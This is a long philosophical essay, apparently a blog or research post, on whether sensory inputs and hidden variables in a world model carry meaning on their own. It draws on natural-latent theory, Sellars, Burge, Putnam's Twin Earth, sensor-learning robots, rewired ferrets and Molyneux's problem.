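In the lamp room, a single minute's readings have no natural latent. One reading leaves a 10 percent chance of being wrong about h, so h isn't redundant. Nothing else works either, because all four pairs of readings can occur, so neither sensor's reading rules out any reading from the other. If the lamp instead stays on or stays off for 100 minutes, and X1 and X2 are the complete records from the two sensors, the majority reading in either record almost certainly gives the lamp's state. The mistakes in the two records are also independent, so the lamp's state is very nearly a natural latent. If Bob's model has no variable for the lamp and simply stores everything sensor 1 recorded, Alice can still recover her lamp variable from that record by taking the majority reading.

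The results allow for small errors of this kind. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch has more heads or more tails. The two batches usually give the same answer, but they often differ if the coin is nearly fair. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

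Redundancy excludes the kind of invented labels that caused trouble for definitions by role. We arbitrarily labelled half the mixed readings 1 and half 0, and nobody could recover those choices from one sensor's record. But redundancy doesn't exclude the rotation. If X1 and X2 are sharp photographs of the same lamp from different positions, each might determine both the lamp's brightness and its height. The pair (z1, z2) is then a natural latent, but so is (u1, u2), since each pair is a function of the other. To single out brightness, we need observables that have only brightness in common, such as a photograph X1 and a light meter reading X2 that the lamp's height doesn't affect. Brightness is a natural latent over these two, but u1 isn't, because the meter reading doesn't determine it.

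The theorem explains well when two agents can translate some of their concepts, assuming they already share observables and can pick out the same ones. It doesn't guarantee that a useful natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell cite the similar representations that researchers find in different neural networks as evidence that concepts often converge. That evidence is encouraging, but many of those networks learned from similar photographs and text, which could explain part of the similarity.

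The guarantee also doesn't determine what the variables stand for in the room. If an engineer replaces the light sensors with pressure mats that happen to give the same statistics, Alice's variable still translates into Bob's, but both now track whether someone is sitting on a sofa.

### What remains of content over histories?

None of these arguments shows that a hidden variable lacks content over histories. Suppose the camera's image is sharp enough to determine brightness and height. Then z1 and u2 are both functions of the image. An image of a bright lamp at average height belongs to the class where z1 is above zero, but not to the class where u2 is above zero. Daniel C's induction pairs each value with the function that produced it, so someone who has the pair knows which class is meant. The rotated model's variables have different contents, but those contents are also definite.

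The observations don't determine which of these functions a model should use. Daniel C could accept this and keep the induction, because it applies equally to every function. He has since treated the choice among them as a separate problem. The lack of a unique function is an objection to his view only if observations are supposed to explain why an agent has the concept of brightness rather than some mixture of brightness and height.

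Some statisticians have argued that hidden variables are just convenient summaries. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt, who wrote in 1984 that latent variables "will never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables". In his example, if we define verbal ability as whatever certain tests have in common, then talking about it is shorthand for the correlations among their scores.

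This fits what a program computes, such as the probability it assigns to h after a given pair of readings. It doesn't fit h itself, because the lamp can be on or off whatever the readings are. After the readings 10, the rival program that treats sensor 1 as always correct assigns probability 1 to the lamp being on. If someone checks and finds the lamp off, the rival was wrong about the lamp, even though it predicted the readings as well as the original program did.

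## Do sensory inputs mean anything on their own?

The induction traces hidden variables back to sensory inputs, so it can't also explain what those inputs mean. Daniel C assumes that we can interpret them without looking at anything else in the model. Whether he is right depends on whether we identify content with histories or environments, and whether a "sensory input" is one reading or a whole history.

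### A 1 from somewhere

If content is a class of histories, a full history trivially picks out itself, as a list of coin tosses does. A single reading is incomplete even in this weak sense. Suppose someone gets the value 1 from the lamp program without knowing which sensor produced it. The pair of readings was 10 or 11 if the value came from sensor 1, and 01 or 11 if it came from sensor 2. They can conclude only that at least one sensor read 1, and even this assumes they know that the 1 is a reading and not, say, the output of XOR.

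Daniel C called a neuron's activation incomplete because one could add the neuron's location in the network. Adding a sensor's location would help interpret a reading of 1 in the same way. He treated sensory inputs differently because he thought everything else derives from them. But the arrangement of the inputs was there before any reading arrived, so it doesn't derive from the readings.

Someone who thinks sensory inputs have meaning on their own can add a label and treat the input as the pair (s1, 1). This picks out the class {10, 11}, the states in which s1 is 1, but "s1" is only a name. Inside the program, an input counts as s1 because of how the functions use it. Swapping s1 and s2 never changes the output of XOR, but it can change the output of a function that returns 1 only when s1 is 1 and s2 is 0. The label therefore gets its significance from the functions that take s1 as an input,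 while the argument requires s1 to have its meaning independently of them.

A complete history of sensory inputs also needs a format to be interpreted. The string 1011 could record two sensors over two minutes, one sensor over four minutes, or four sensors over one minute. A defender could reasonably reply that a history includes its format, but then it is complete only because we defined it to include the format.

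Near the end of the dialogue, Daniel C says he wants every variable to come with a description of its format that shows how later variables can use it. For a computed object, f and r describe how the value came about, and u covers the rest. A sensory input has no f or r, because nothing in the model computed it, so it has only u, which concerns how other objects use the value. Under his final scheme, then, sensory inputs seem to be the least self-explanatory objects.

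### Can a learner work out the labels?

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, gave a learning program control of a simulated robot without telling it what any sensor or motor did. The robot moved around a 6-by-4-metre room with obstacles, and its sensors produced 29 numbers. Of these, 24 were supposed to give the distance to the nearest object in different directions, but one was defective and always read 0.2. Another number gave the battery voltage, and the last four formed a compass. The program chose motor signals at random, held each choice for a second, and collected 3,000 sets of readings in five simulated minutes.

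The program then compared every pair of sensors in two ways. First, it calculated the average difference between their readings at the same moment. If two sensors read 0.5 and 0.6 at one moment and 0.7 and 0.5 at the next, the average difference is 0.15. The average difference is small for neighbouring distance sensors, because they usually point at nearly the same thing. Second, it compared how often each sensor's readings fell in each part of the range, which separates a touch sensor that can only output 0 or 1 from a light sensor that can output anything in between.

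The program counted two sensors as similar if, on both measures, the difference between them was less than twice the difference between each one and its own closest match. It then joined chains of similar sensors into groups, so distance sensors on opposite sides of the robot could belong to the same group. The 23 working distance sensors formed one group, and each of the other six inputs formed a group of its own.

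To find the group's layout, the program looked for positions whose distances from one another matched the average differences. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation, and the positions formed a ring with a gap where the defective sensor was. Pierce and Kuipers also tried the method on a small camera that moved over a picture, and the method recovered the camera's 5-by-5 grid of light sensors.

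This answers the problem of the missing label well, because the method never uses the order in which the inputs arrive. However, the information came from comparing the sensors over thousands of moments. The experiment gives no reason to think a single reading has content, although it does suggest that a long history of readings contains more than a list of numbers.

The program also recovered only relations between the sensors. Distances between points stay the same if we rotate or reflect the ring, so this step couldn't determine which sensor faced forward. It couldn't determine that the sensors measured distance either, because a ring of thermometers would give much the same picture in a room where the temperature varied smoothly from place to place. Pierce and Kuipers supplied the names "battery voltage" and "east", and the program didn't even group the four parts of the compass together.

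The method assumes that neighbouring sensors behave alike. This assumption was easy to satisfy in the simulation because the sensors had no noise and nothing in the room moved except the robot. Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later described the result as a solution to "a very restricted version" of the problem in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*.

### Discovering space by moving

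Pierce and Kuipers recovered the arrangement of the sensors. In *Is There Something Out There?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) designed a procedure to let a simulated organism work out the dimension of the space outside its body. The organism had arbitrary connections to its sensors and muscles.

Suppose an organism has a light sensor that slides along a rail, and a lamp slides along another rail beside it. When someone moves the lamp 10 cm to the right, the sensor's reading changes. The organism can cancel the change by moving the sensor 10 cm to the right as well. It doesn't need to know what the reading measures, only that the reading is the same as before. If someone recodes the signals so that each old value gets its own new value, equal readings will still be equal, and the same movement will still cancel the change.

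On the rail, only one independent movement can cancel a change this way. A rigid body in ordinary space has six, because it can move in three directions and turn about three axes. An organism that counts these movements can therefore learn something about space without knowing how its sensors work.

A follow-up by Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, used the simulated head of a rat. It had 80 light-sensitive cells, two ears and eight whiskers, and the simulation mixed these 90 signals at random into 300 inputs. The learner also had 300 motor outputs, which controlled the head and eyes through another random mixture. It made three counts:

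- When only the body moved, the inputs could change in 14 independent ways. Six came from moving and turning the head, six from turning the two eyes, and two from changing how much light each eye let in.
- When only the surroundings moved, there were 27 ways, because each of nine lights could move in three directions.
- When the learner combined the two lists, it found only 35 independent ways in total.

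The two lists contain 14 and 27 changes, but there are only 35 distinct changes, so six must be on both lists. These six are the changes the rat can cancel by moving its head as a rigid whole. The learner also found motor commands that produced such movements, although it couldn't yet distinguish straight movements from turns.

This result comes closer to being about the world, because the number six reflects the simulated space and doesn't depend on how the signals are coded. But inputs alone were not enough to find it. The learner had to compare them with its own motor commands, during one period when its surroundings stayed still and another when its body did.

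The number also isn't labelled as the dimension of space. According to the documentation of a related simulation, Neurorobotics Project's *Organism #3*, the count should go up by one if the organism can control how wide its eyes open. It could then cancel a change in a lamp's brightness by opening or closing them, which has nothing to do with position. We know which six dimensions are spatial because we know how the simulation works. For the organism, they are a structure it can use, and Newman's objection applies to anyone who thinks the structure alone makes them about space. The organism is causally connected to a particular space, but then those connections help explain the content.

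### Harwood's two listeners

If an observation instead means the class of environments that could have produced it, Harwood's example of the two listeners is a good test of whether sensory inputs are complete. Daniel C replied that only the listeners' subjective interpretations of the recording differ.

He is right that a listener's knowledge doesn't change what the recording is evidence for. A recording of a shopkeeper saying that the shop closes at six is evidence that it does, even if nobody who hears it speaks English. But Harwood had asked how anyone could interpret the input in isolation. A listener who knows English works out the closing time using things learned earlier, and a listener who doesn't know English can't work it out from the sounds alone. So the class of environments may be objective, but relational completeness requires that we be able to read it from the input, and we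 can't.

The class may also be too broad to be the meaning. Suppose the recording contains only a syllable that English speakers hear as "nine" and German speakers hear as "nein", which means "no". The class includes rooms where someone is counting in English and rooms where someone is refusing in German. An English listener and a German listener would each pick out a different part of this class, and at most one of them would have understood the speaker correctly. They couldn't tell which one from the sound alone, and would have to find out from other observations what language the speaker was using.

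In the lamp room, the class for s1 = 1 includes situations where the lamp is off and sensor 1 is wrong. Whenever the reading occurs, the actual situation belongs to this class. If the reading represents the class, then it can't be false, even when sensor 1 reads 1 in complete darkness. Many philosophers think that a state represents something only if it could misrepresent it, so on their view the reading can't represent this class.

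Daniel C could make errors possible by restricting the class to likely environments, or to those where the sensors work normally. But the reading doesn't determine what is likely or normal. The lamp program represents a sensor's reliability by how often it matches h, so inside the program a reading can count as a mistake only relative to a hidden variable.

### Sellars and the myth of the Given

*Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, which began as lectures Sellars gave in London in 1956, is the classic attack on the idea that experience comes with its meaning attached. He called this idea the Myth of the Given. His first target was the theory of sense data, which holds that when we look at a tomato we are directly aware of a red patch in our experience, and that this kind of awareness supports all our other knowledge of the world.

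Sellars argued that defenders of the theory tended to accept three claims that can't all be true:

(A) If someone senses a red patch, they know, without inferring it, that the patch is red. (B) Nobody has to learn to sense red patches. (C) People have to learn how to know that something is red, or that anything belongs to a certain kind.

Three claims about sensing can't all be true: sensing something red involves knowing that it is red, we don't have to learn how to sense, and we do have to learn how to know that something is red. If the first two are true, newborn babies can already know that something is red, so the third is false. Empiricists are usually reluctant to give up the third claim because they think we learn to classify things. Giving up the second would make sensing an acquired skill, unlike feeling a pain or an itch. Giving up the first would make sensing something that merely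 happens to a person, which may still be necessary for knowledge but isn't knowledge itself.

Sellars accepted that sensations exist, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains that he even thought we can know our own sensations directly. But he objected to assuming that a sensation "of" a red triangle is about a triangle in the way that a thought "of" a celestial city is about a city. He thought we could resist treating sensations as a kind of thought, even though the two phrases have the same grammar.

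Claim B is true of the sensors in the lamp room, since nobody had to teach them to output 1. If learning to recognise light takes more than this, then s1 = 1 isn't knowledge that there is light. A defender can correctly reply that states can have content without being knowledge. But the sense-datum theorist thought sensations had content because they took sensing to be a way of knowing. Without claim A, the defender has to provide another reason.

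Sellars also argued that we can't understand how things look until we understand how they are. He imagined John, who works in a necktie shop and has only seen colours in normal light. After someone installs electric lighting, John tells a neighbour that a tie is green. The neighbour takes him outside, where they both see it is blue. Eventually John learns to say that the tie looks green in the shop.

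Sellars thought that John still uses the concept of being green when he says "it looks green", even though he may seem to be reporting a simpler and safer kind of fact. John is reporting an experience just like seeing that something is green, but without claiming that the tie is green. To do this, he has to know what it is for a tie to be green and in what conditions things look the colour they are.

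A tie can look red without looking any particular shade of red, just as someone can believe that a monument is tall without believing that it has any particular height. Such an unspecific experience is easier to understand if it involves the claim that the tie is red. It would be puzzling if looking red were just a natural property of the experience.

If Sellars is right, we can't start with "looks green" and use it to define "is green". He concluded that nobody can have the concept of green without having many other concepts, which is a form of holism. We can still learn to respond to colours one at a time, but on his view these habits don't amount to concepts until we have the other concepts too.

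Roderick Chisholm, who defended a version of the empiricist view, answered that "looks green" can also describe an experience directly, without comparing it to anything. Someone who had always lived under green light could have such experiences without knowing what colour things were. This seems right about the experiences, but Sellars's argument is mainly about the concepts we use to report them, and a light sensor doesn't make reports. Sellars therefore hasn't shown that s1 = 1 means nothing, but he does make it hard to claim that s1 = 1 means "it looks bright to sensor 1" before there is any idea of brightness.

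### Causes and reasons

In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), Donald Davidson held that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. A knock on the head might cause someone to believe that it is Tuesday, but it isn't evidence that it is Tuesday. Sensations also cause beliefs, but in his view they can't justify those beliefs, because they have no content that could be true or false. If a sensation did have such content, for example that there is a light ahead, that content could be false and would need justification too.

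A sensor produces a voltage, which causes a memory cell to store a 1. The program then uses Bayes' rule to relate the statement that s1 is 1 to the statement that h is 1. Bayes' rule applies to statements rather than voltages, so something must first determine which statement the voltage corresponds to. A wire by itself explains only how the voltage reached the memory cell, not which statement it corresponds to.

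But Davidson's main claim is about justification, and a cause might help determine what a belief is about even if it can't justify the belief. Davidson himself thought that the simplest beliefs are usually about their typical causes, which he took to be objects in the world around us, not sensations.

### When does a signal become a perception?

Tyler Burge agreed that receiving a signal isn't enough to represent something. But in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argued that philosophers such as Sellars and Davidson had set the requirements for perception too high, because animals and young children can perceive things without being able to give reasons or think about how things look.

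Burge distinguished perceiving from registering. A state registers a stimulus if it reliably depends on the stimulus and this is useful to the organism. Some bacteria, for example, swim along magnetic field lines. We can explain this by describing how the field turns them and why that helps them survive, without saying that a bacterium is right or wrong about an object.

In Burge's view, perception begins when a system can separate an object's features from changes in the signals the system receives. When a friend walks from two metres away to four, her image on your retina becomes half as tall, but she doesn't appear to shrink. Your visual system combines the size of the image with information about distance to estimate her height, and the estimate stays roughly the same as she moves. This estimate is about the friend, and it can be wrong, as when someone mistakes a nearby doll for a distant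 person.

Burge's theory is the most direct challenge to premise 1, which says that sensory variables have content. On this theory, the size of the image is an input, but it only registers light. The visual system computes the first state that has content about the world. Daniel C's induction could still assign this state a class of histories, but it couldn't pass on content about objects from the inputs, because the inputs wouldn't have any.

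Calling a reading correct about the light at the sensor seems to add nothing to saying that the light caused it, so a defender would have trouble arguing that each input has content about that light. The defender can more plausibly object that Burge's line isn't sharp. Suppose a programmer makes the lamp program subtract daylight from the readings, so that its estimate of h stays the same from noon to midnight. This is a simple version of what the visual system does with size, and it isn't obvious whether the program now perceives the lamp.

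### Does experience have content by its nature?

Other philosophers think that conscious experience can provide what Sellars and Davidson said was missing. Laurence BonJour spent much of his career attacking the Given but changed his mind around 2000. He had argued that an experience either amounts to a claim, which then needs justification, or doesn't, in which case it can't justify anything. He later thought he had overlooked that being aware of what is in a conscious experience is part of having it, not a further judgement about it. Someone who believes they are experiencing a red patch above a green one can therefore compare this description with the experience itself.

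Richard Fumerton gave a related account based on acquaintance, a direct relation between a person and something present to their mind. Suppose someone is in pain and thinks "I am in pain". On Fumerton's view, they know this without inference if they are acquainted with the pain, with the thought, and with the match between the two. Acquaintance is not a belief, so it needs no justification of its own.

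In the usual objection, someone glances at a hen with 48 visible speckles. All 48 may appear in the experience, but the person can't tell that there are 48 without counting. Fumerton can reply that the person isn't acquainted with the match between the number and the speckles. That may rescue his account of knowledge, but it doesn't help much to explain where content comes from, because the thought "I am in pain" already has a meaning before anyone compares it with the pain.

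Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that some experiences are about things simply because of what it is like to have them. Terence Horgan and John Tienson (2002) argued for this by imagining two people with exactly the same experiences but completely different surroundings. For example, one might see a lamp on a table while the other is a brain in a vat whose experiences come from a computer. It seems to both that there is a lamp on a table. Only the first is right, but both experiences represent their surroundings in the same way.

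Angela Mendelovici (2018) goes further and identifies the basic kind of content with what the experience is like. One of her arguments is that tracking theories give colour experiences the wrong content. On these theories, an experience of blue represents whatever it reliably tracks, which is something like a surface's tendency to reflect certain wavelengths of light. But the experience seems to present a simple quality spread over the surface.

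These arguments are the best reason to think that something in the mind could be semantically basic, but they are controversial. Opponents can deny that the brain in the vat represents a lamp, or say that experiences don't reveal everything about what they represent. Also, s1 = 1 could be basic in this way only if the sensor's output were an experience or part of one, and nothing about a light sensor gives us reason to think it is.

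Uriah Kriegel (2011) allows states that aren't conscious to have content, but only in a derived sense. They mean what a suitable conscious interpreter would take them to mean. On that account, s1 = 1 could mean that there is light, but the meaning would come from an outside interpreter.

The theory wouldn't obviously support premise 1 even for people. We experience a lamp at a certain distance, with its size and colour already adjusted for the conditions, rather than the signals that leave the retina. The brain has to do a great deal of processing before we have this experience. If content begins with experience, the basic states are results of that processing, not sensory inputs. They may be basic in meaning even though the brain derives them fairly late.

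### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

If a sensory signal has a meaning of its own, it should keep that meaning when it reaches an unusual part of the brain. William James speculated in 1892 that if we could connect our eyes to the nerves for hearing, and our ears to the nerves for sight, we would hear lightning and see thunder. On his view, our experience depends on which part of the brain receives the signal.

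Mriganka Sur's laboratory redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the auditory pathway of newborn ferrets. The auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequency. Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that in these ferrets it contained a two-dimensional map of the retina instead (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*). Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found that the auditory cortex also developed groups of cells that preferred edges at the same angle, as the visual cortex does (*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*).

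Maps in the cortex don't tell us how the animals use the signals. *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (von Melchner, Pallas and Sur, 2000) tested this in ferrets with only one side of the brain rewired. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, the ferrets first learned to go one way when they saw a light with the normal side and the other way when they heard a sound. The researchers then showed them a light that only the rewired side could detect. If the signal was like a sound to them, they should have gone the way they had learned for sounds, but they went the way they had learned for lights. They could also distinguish striped patterns with the rewired side, though not as finely as with the normal one.

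The experiment shows that the ferrets grouped the light with other lights and not with sounds. This is weaker than the conclusion in Mind Hacks that they experienced the light as visual, but it is still evidence against the idea that the brain area receiving a signal determines its meaning. It suggests that the input from the nerve matters more.

A defender of observations can welcome that result, but it doesn't show that a single input has content. A nerve impulse from the eye is much like one from the ear, and nothing about a single impulse marks it as visual. The ferrets had grown up with their new connections, so they had had plenty of time to learn that signals from the two sides changed in similar ways, for example when something moved across their field of view. James was imagining an exchange in someone who had already learned to see and hear, and we can't infer what would happen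 on the first day of that exchange from animals that grew up with different connections.

### Do newly sighted people recognise shapes?

Experiments on people who gain sight later in life help test whether visual input means anything on its own. In 1688 William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which just by looking if he suddenly gained his sight. Locke agreed with Molyneux that he couldn't.

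Richard Held and colleagues (2011) tested a version of the question with five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth because of cataracts or a clouded cornea. Within about two days of each patient's eye surgery, the researchers gave the patient an object made from large toy blocks and then offered two objects, one of which had the same shape. They used 20 pairs of objects, and a patient who guessed would be right half the time.

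| How they examined the first object | How they examined the two choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Touch | 98% |
| Sight | Sight | 92% |
| Touch | Sight | 58% |

The patients could match shapes by sight alone or by touch alone, but they did little better than chance when they had to identify by sight a shape they had only touched. The researchers later retested some of the patients, who had improved a great deal, one of them within a week and without special training.

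The obvious interpretation is that people have to learn how seen shapes correspond to felt ones. Held and colleagues relied on the patients' 92 percent score in matching objects by sight to show that they could see well enough. The philosopher John Schwenkler objected that the patients could have matched two views of an object by comparing edges or patches of light, without seeing how its parts were arranged in depth. If so, they failed to match sight with touch because they couldn't yet see the shape, and we still don't know whether someone who could see it would recognise it as the one they had felt. Schwenkler suggested letting patients move around the objects, or using flat figures with raised outlines, which would require less depth perception.

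Even without this problem, the result would fit two different accounts of content. George Berkeley thought sight and touch each have their own objects, and that we learn from experience which ones go together. On his view, the patients' visual experiences had content from the start but weren't yet connected to felt shapes. Someone who starts from relations could say instead that the visual signals weren't about shape at all until the patients had connected them with touch and movement.

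The patients' success at matching one sight with another doesn't show which of these is right. Matching two signals only requires detecting that they are alike, which a system can do whether or not they mean anything. For example, a program that has no information about what its sensors measure can still detect that two readings of 1 are the same.

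## Must all information about meaning come from inside the model?

Daniel C's second premise is that everything that fixes a variable's meaning is in the world model. If he is right, two agents with identical models must have variables with identical meanings.

Suppose two robots run the same program and have the same memories. Each has an accurate light sensor and an accurate heat sensor. In robot A, the light sensor supplies s1 and the heat sensor supplies s2. In robot B, the wires are swapped, so the heat sensor supplies s1 and the light sensor supplies s2. Robot A is in a bright, cool room and robot B is in a dark, warm one, so both programs receive s1 = 1 and s2 = 0. If A's room is always bright exactly when B's is warm, and warm exactly when B's is bright, every variable will always have the same value in both programs.

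| Readings | Robot A's room | Robot B's room |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bright and cool | Dark and warm |
| 01 | Dark and warm | Bright and cool |
| 11 | Bright and warm | Bright and warm |
| 00 | Dark and cool | Dark and cool |

Both robots run the same program, so their content over histories is the same. But if the wiring determines content over environments, s1 = 1 corresponds to bright rooms for robot A and warm rooms for robot B.

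In an ordinary house, the two programs wouldn't stay identical for long. A lamp lights a room at once but a heater takes a while to warm it, so each program would soon learn that one of its inputs changes slowly, and that input would be different in the two programs. But the example only requires that both robots could receive the same stream of readings, which we could arrange with a heater that works very quickly. Even a program that has learned which input is slow still has no information that this input measures heat.

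The crossed wires don't affect every variable. The state (XOR, 1) means that exactly one of the two sensors reads 1, which corresponds to the same rooms for both robots. This derived state therefore keeps its content over environments even though the content of the inputs it came from changes. That is a problem for the view that sensory inputs are the fixed points of an interpretation.

### Who supplies the environments?

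In his longer reply to Harwood, Daniel C said that the meaning of an observation is the class of environments that can produce it. Finding this class requires information from some source.

Information about meaning could come from inside the model. Suppose both robots' programs include a line stating that s1 reports light and s2 reports heat. For both robots, the readings 10 would then represent a bright, cool room, and robot B would be wrong about its room. An advantage of this account is that it allows for mistakes. But editing the line would change the content of s1. That content would therefore depend on another part of the model, which would make s1 incomplete by Daniel C's own definition. We would also have to explain what makes the line's symbol for light stand for light.

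Alternatively, the information could come from the world, through the actual sensors and wires. The table then gives the right contents, and no line of code can change them. This fits Daniel C's description of the class as objective and independent of the observer. But the two robots have identical models and different contents, so something outside the model helps determine the contents. His longer reply would then contradict the assumption behind his short one.

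He might try to avoid the choice by counting the sensors and wires as part of the environment. The class for 10 would then contain every combination of a room and a set of wires that produces 10. This class is the same for both robots, and we don't need the rest of the program to find it. But if the wires can lead to any kind of sensor, the readings no longer rule out any room, and we would learn from 10 only that the room and the wires together produce it. Even a bright, warm room produces 10 if s1 comes from a light sensor and s2 from a sensor that outputs 1 only in the cold.

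### What if the interpreter already knows the sensors?

Daniel C could give a better reply by making a weaker claim, that sensory inputs are complete for an interpreter who already knows the sensor interface. The interface covers which sensor supplies each input, in what format, and how that sensor responds to its surroundings. An interpreter who knows this can work out which rooms would produce a given reading without looking at anything else in the model.

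The dialogue allows this reading. Daniel C defines incompleteness only in terms of additions from the world model, and the interface isn't part of the world model. He already makes the completeness of computed objects depend on knowing which functions are under consideration.

This version suits his purpose. The engineers who build an AI system usually know which input comes from the camera. The camera also stays the same while the system's world model changes, so an interpretation that starts from the camera is more likely to survive those changes than one that starts from a neuron. The interface also supplies the labels and format that a bare string of readings lacks.

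However, the interface is a substantial addition. To list the rooms that would produce a given image, the interpreter needs a way of describing rooms, and so brings an ontology as well as the wiring diagram. Someone who had never heard of infrared light would list the wrong environments for an infrared camera. More importantly, the interpreter supplies the connection between the readings and the world, much as the engineer did by announcing that h = 1 means the lamp is on. That is acceptable in engineering, but it doesn't ground the readings.

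### An agent's Umwelt

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. A bee and a person in the same meadow have different Umwelten, because the bee responds to only some of what the person sees. Ay and Löhr (2015) defined this idea mathematically in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, and their definitions show what has to come from outside an agent.

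They describe a loop between an agent and the world. At each moment, the sensors take a value that depends on the state of the world, the agent updates its memory and acts, and the action helps determine the world's next state. A function β gives the probability of each sensor value in each world state. Another function, α, gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.

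An event is a set of world states, such as all states in which the room is bright. An agent can distinguish an event if its internal state determines whether the world is in that set. If it can distinguish two events, it can also distinguish their union, their intersection and their complements. A collection of sets closed under these operations, including unions of infinite sequences, is called a σ-algebra.

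Suppose rooms differ only in whether they are bright and whether they are warm. There are then four kinds of room, and an observer who can tell them all apart can distinguish 2^4 = 16 events. A robot with only a light sensor can distinguish just four of these events, namely "bright", "dark", the event that includes every room and the event that includes none. These four form a subalgebra of the observer's sixteen. If we replace the light sensor with a heat sensor without changing the program, the robot gets a different subalgebra, with "warm" and "cool" in place of "bright" and "dark".

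Here the formalism is consistent with the view that the world supplies the environments. The events are sets of world states. To work out which ones the agent can distinguish, we need β, which describes how the world affects the sensors and isn't part of the agent's program.

An agent's Umwelt determines which differences in the world can show up in its readings, but we need further information to say which reading goes with which room. Robots A and B each have both sensors, so both can distinguish all sixteen events, and their Umwelten are the same. But the readings 10 go with a bright, cool room for one robot and a dark, warm room for the other.

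Ay and Löhr also consider what an agent could find out over time. They call two world states equivalent if both lead to the same probabilities for every sequence of readings, whatever the agent does. In one of their examples, the world has five states and the agent only watches.

| State | Reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2 or 3, equally likely |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
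| 4 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 |

If the world starts in state 1, 4 or 5, the readings look like an endless series of fair coin tosses, so the agent could watch forever without finding out which of the three states the world started in. When the world starts in state 1, the second reading is random only because the world has moved to either state 2 or state 3. An outside observer who knows how the states change can tell state 1 from the other two, because only state 1 leads to states 2 and 3.

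Ay and Löhr prove that, under some technical conditions, we can always replace the world's real mechanism with an imaginary one that produces the same readings and uses only distinctions the agent can make. In the example, we could imagine that state 1 leads straight to state 4. A model built this way would predict the agent's readings perfectly, though they note it could still be wrong about aspects of the world that the agent can't infer. This supports those who want to explain meaning from inside the model, since prediction never requires anything more. But such a model isn't entirely internal, because the agent's distinctions are still distinctions among states of the world, and β connects the two.

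In his proof, Daniel C treats a set of complete objects as complete because we can intersect their classes. Ay and Löhr point out that if one sensor detects one event and a second sensor detects another, it follows logically that the world is in the intersection of the two events, but perhaps no part of the agent registers this. So the intersection may be available to an interpreter but not to the agent.

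Their other remark supports the view that meaning comes from observations. They compare an agent that observes but can't act with one that acts but has no sensors. The observer can still have an Umwelt, but the actor has none, since only someone else can see what its actions do. In their construction, the agent starts with the distinctions its sensors make and uses its actions to gain more. Sensing therefore has priority, but only in what an agent can distinguish.

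### Twin Earth

Many philosophers had already concluded, for other reasons, that meaning depends partly on what is outside the thinker. This view is called externalism about content, and the most famous argument for it comes from Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 imagined a planet called Twin Earth. It is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a complicated chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviated as XYZ, instead of H2O. The liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst in the same way.

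Putnam set the story in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water. A man on Earth has an exact counterpart on Twin Earth, with the same experiences and inner states. (Human bodies contain water, so the two would differ physically, but the argument works just as well with aluminium.) Each points at a lake and says "that's water". Putnam held that the man on Earth is talking about H2O and his counterpart about XYZ. If someone secretly brought a glass of XYZ to Earth and the man called it water, he would be mistaken. So two people can have the same inner states and still mean different things.

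In the crossed-wires example, robots A and B have different sensors on the same input, whereas the two men here have the same kind of eyes and tongues. An interpreter who knew everything about how those sense organs work would assign both men the same class of environments, since lakes of either liquid would produce the same experiences. So if Putnam is right, even content over environments is too coarse to determine what "water" refers to. We also need to know which liquid the speaker and his community have been dealing with.

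Some people don't share Putnam's intuition. One could argue that in 1750 the word "water" covered both liquids, and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. The crossed-wires example is a better test of premise 2 because it doesn't depend on what anyone would say about an unfamiliar chemical.

In 1979 Tyler Burge extended externalism from natural substances to social conventions. He described a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. This is false, because arthritis affects only joints. But if the man had grown up with the same inner states in a community that also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, his words would have expressed a different and possibly true belief. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, treats these two kinds of outside influence separately, as causal and social grounding, and adds functional grounding. Lyre thinks a system can have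 each kind of grounding in varying degrees.

### Information and its mistakes

Putnam's argument suggests that causes matter but doesn't explain how a cause gives a state its content. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that such an explanation must begin with natural relations that don't already involve meaning, or it would be circular. One candidate is the relation between smoke and fire. Fire causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire whether or not anyone sees it.

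Fred Dretske gave the classic version of this idea in 1981. Under his strict definition, a signal carries the information that the lamp is on only if, given what the receiver already knows, it raises the probability that the lamp is on from below 1 to exactly 1. In the lamp room, the probability is 0.9 after s1 = 1 and about 0.99 after both sensors read 1, so neither signal carries that information.

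The definition has a problem even if the sensor is perfect. A signal can carry the information that the lamp is on only if the lamp is on, so no signal can carry false information, but beliefs can be false. Suppose that sensor 1 always reads 1 when the lamp is on, and also when headlights shine through the window. A reading of 1 then carries only the information that either the lamp is on or there are headlights at the window. If we identify the reading's content with the information it carries, a 1 caused by headlights is never an error, because the reading meant "lamp or headlights" all along. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

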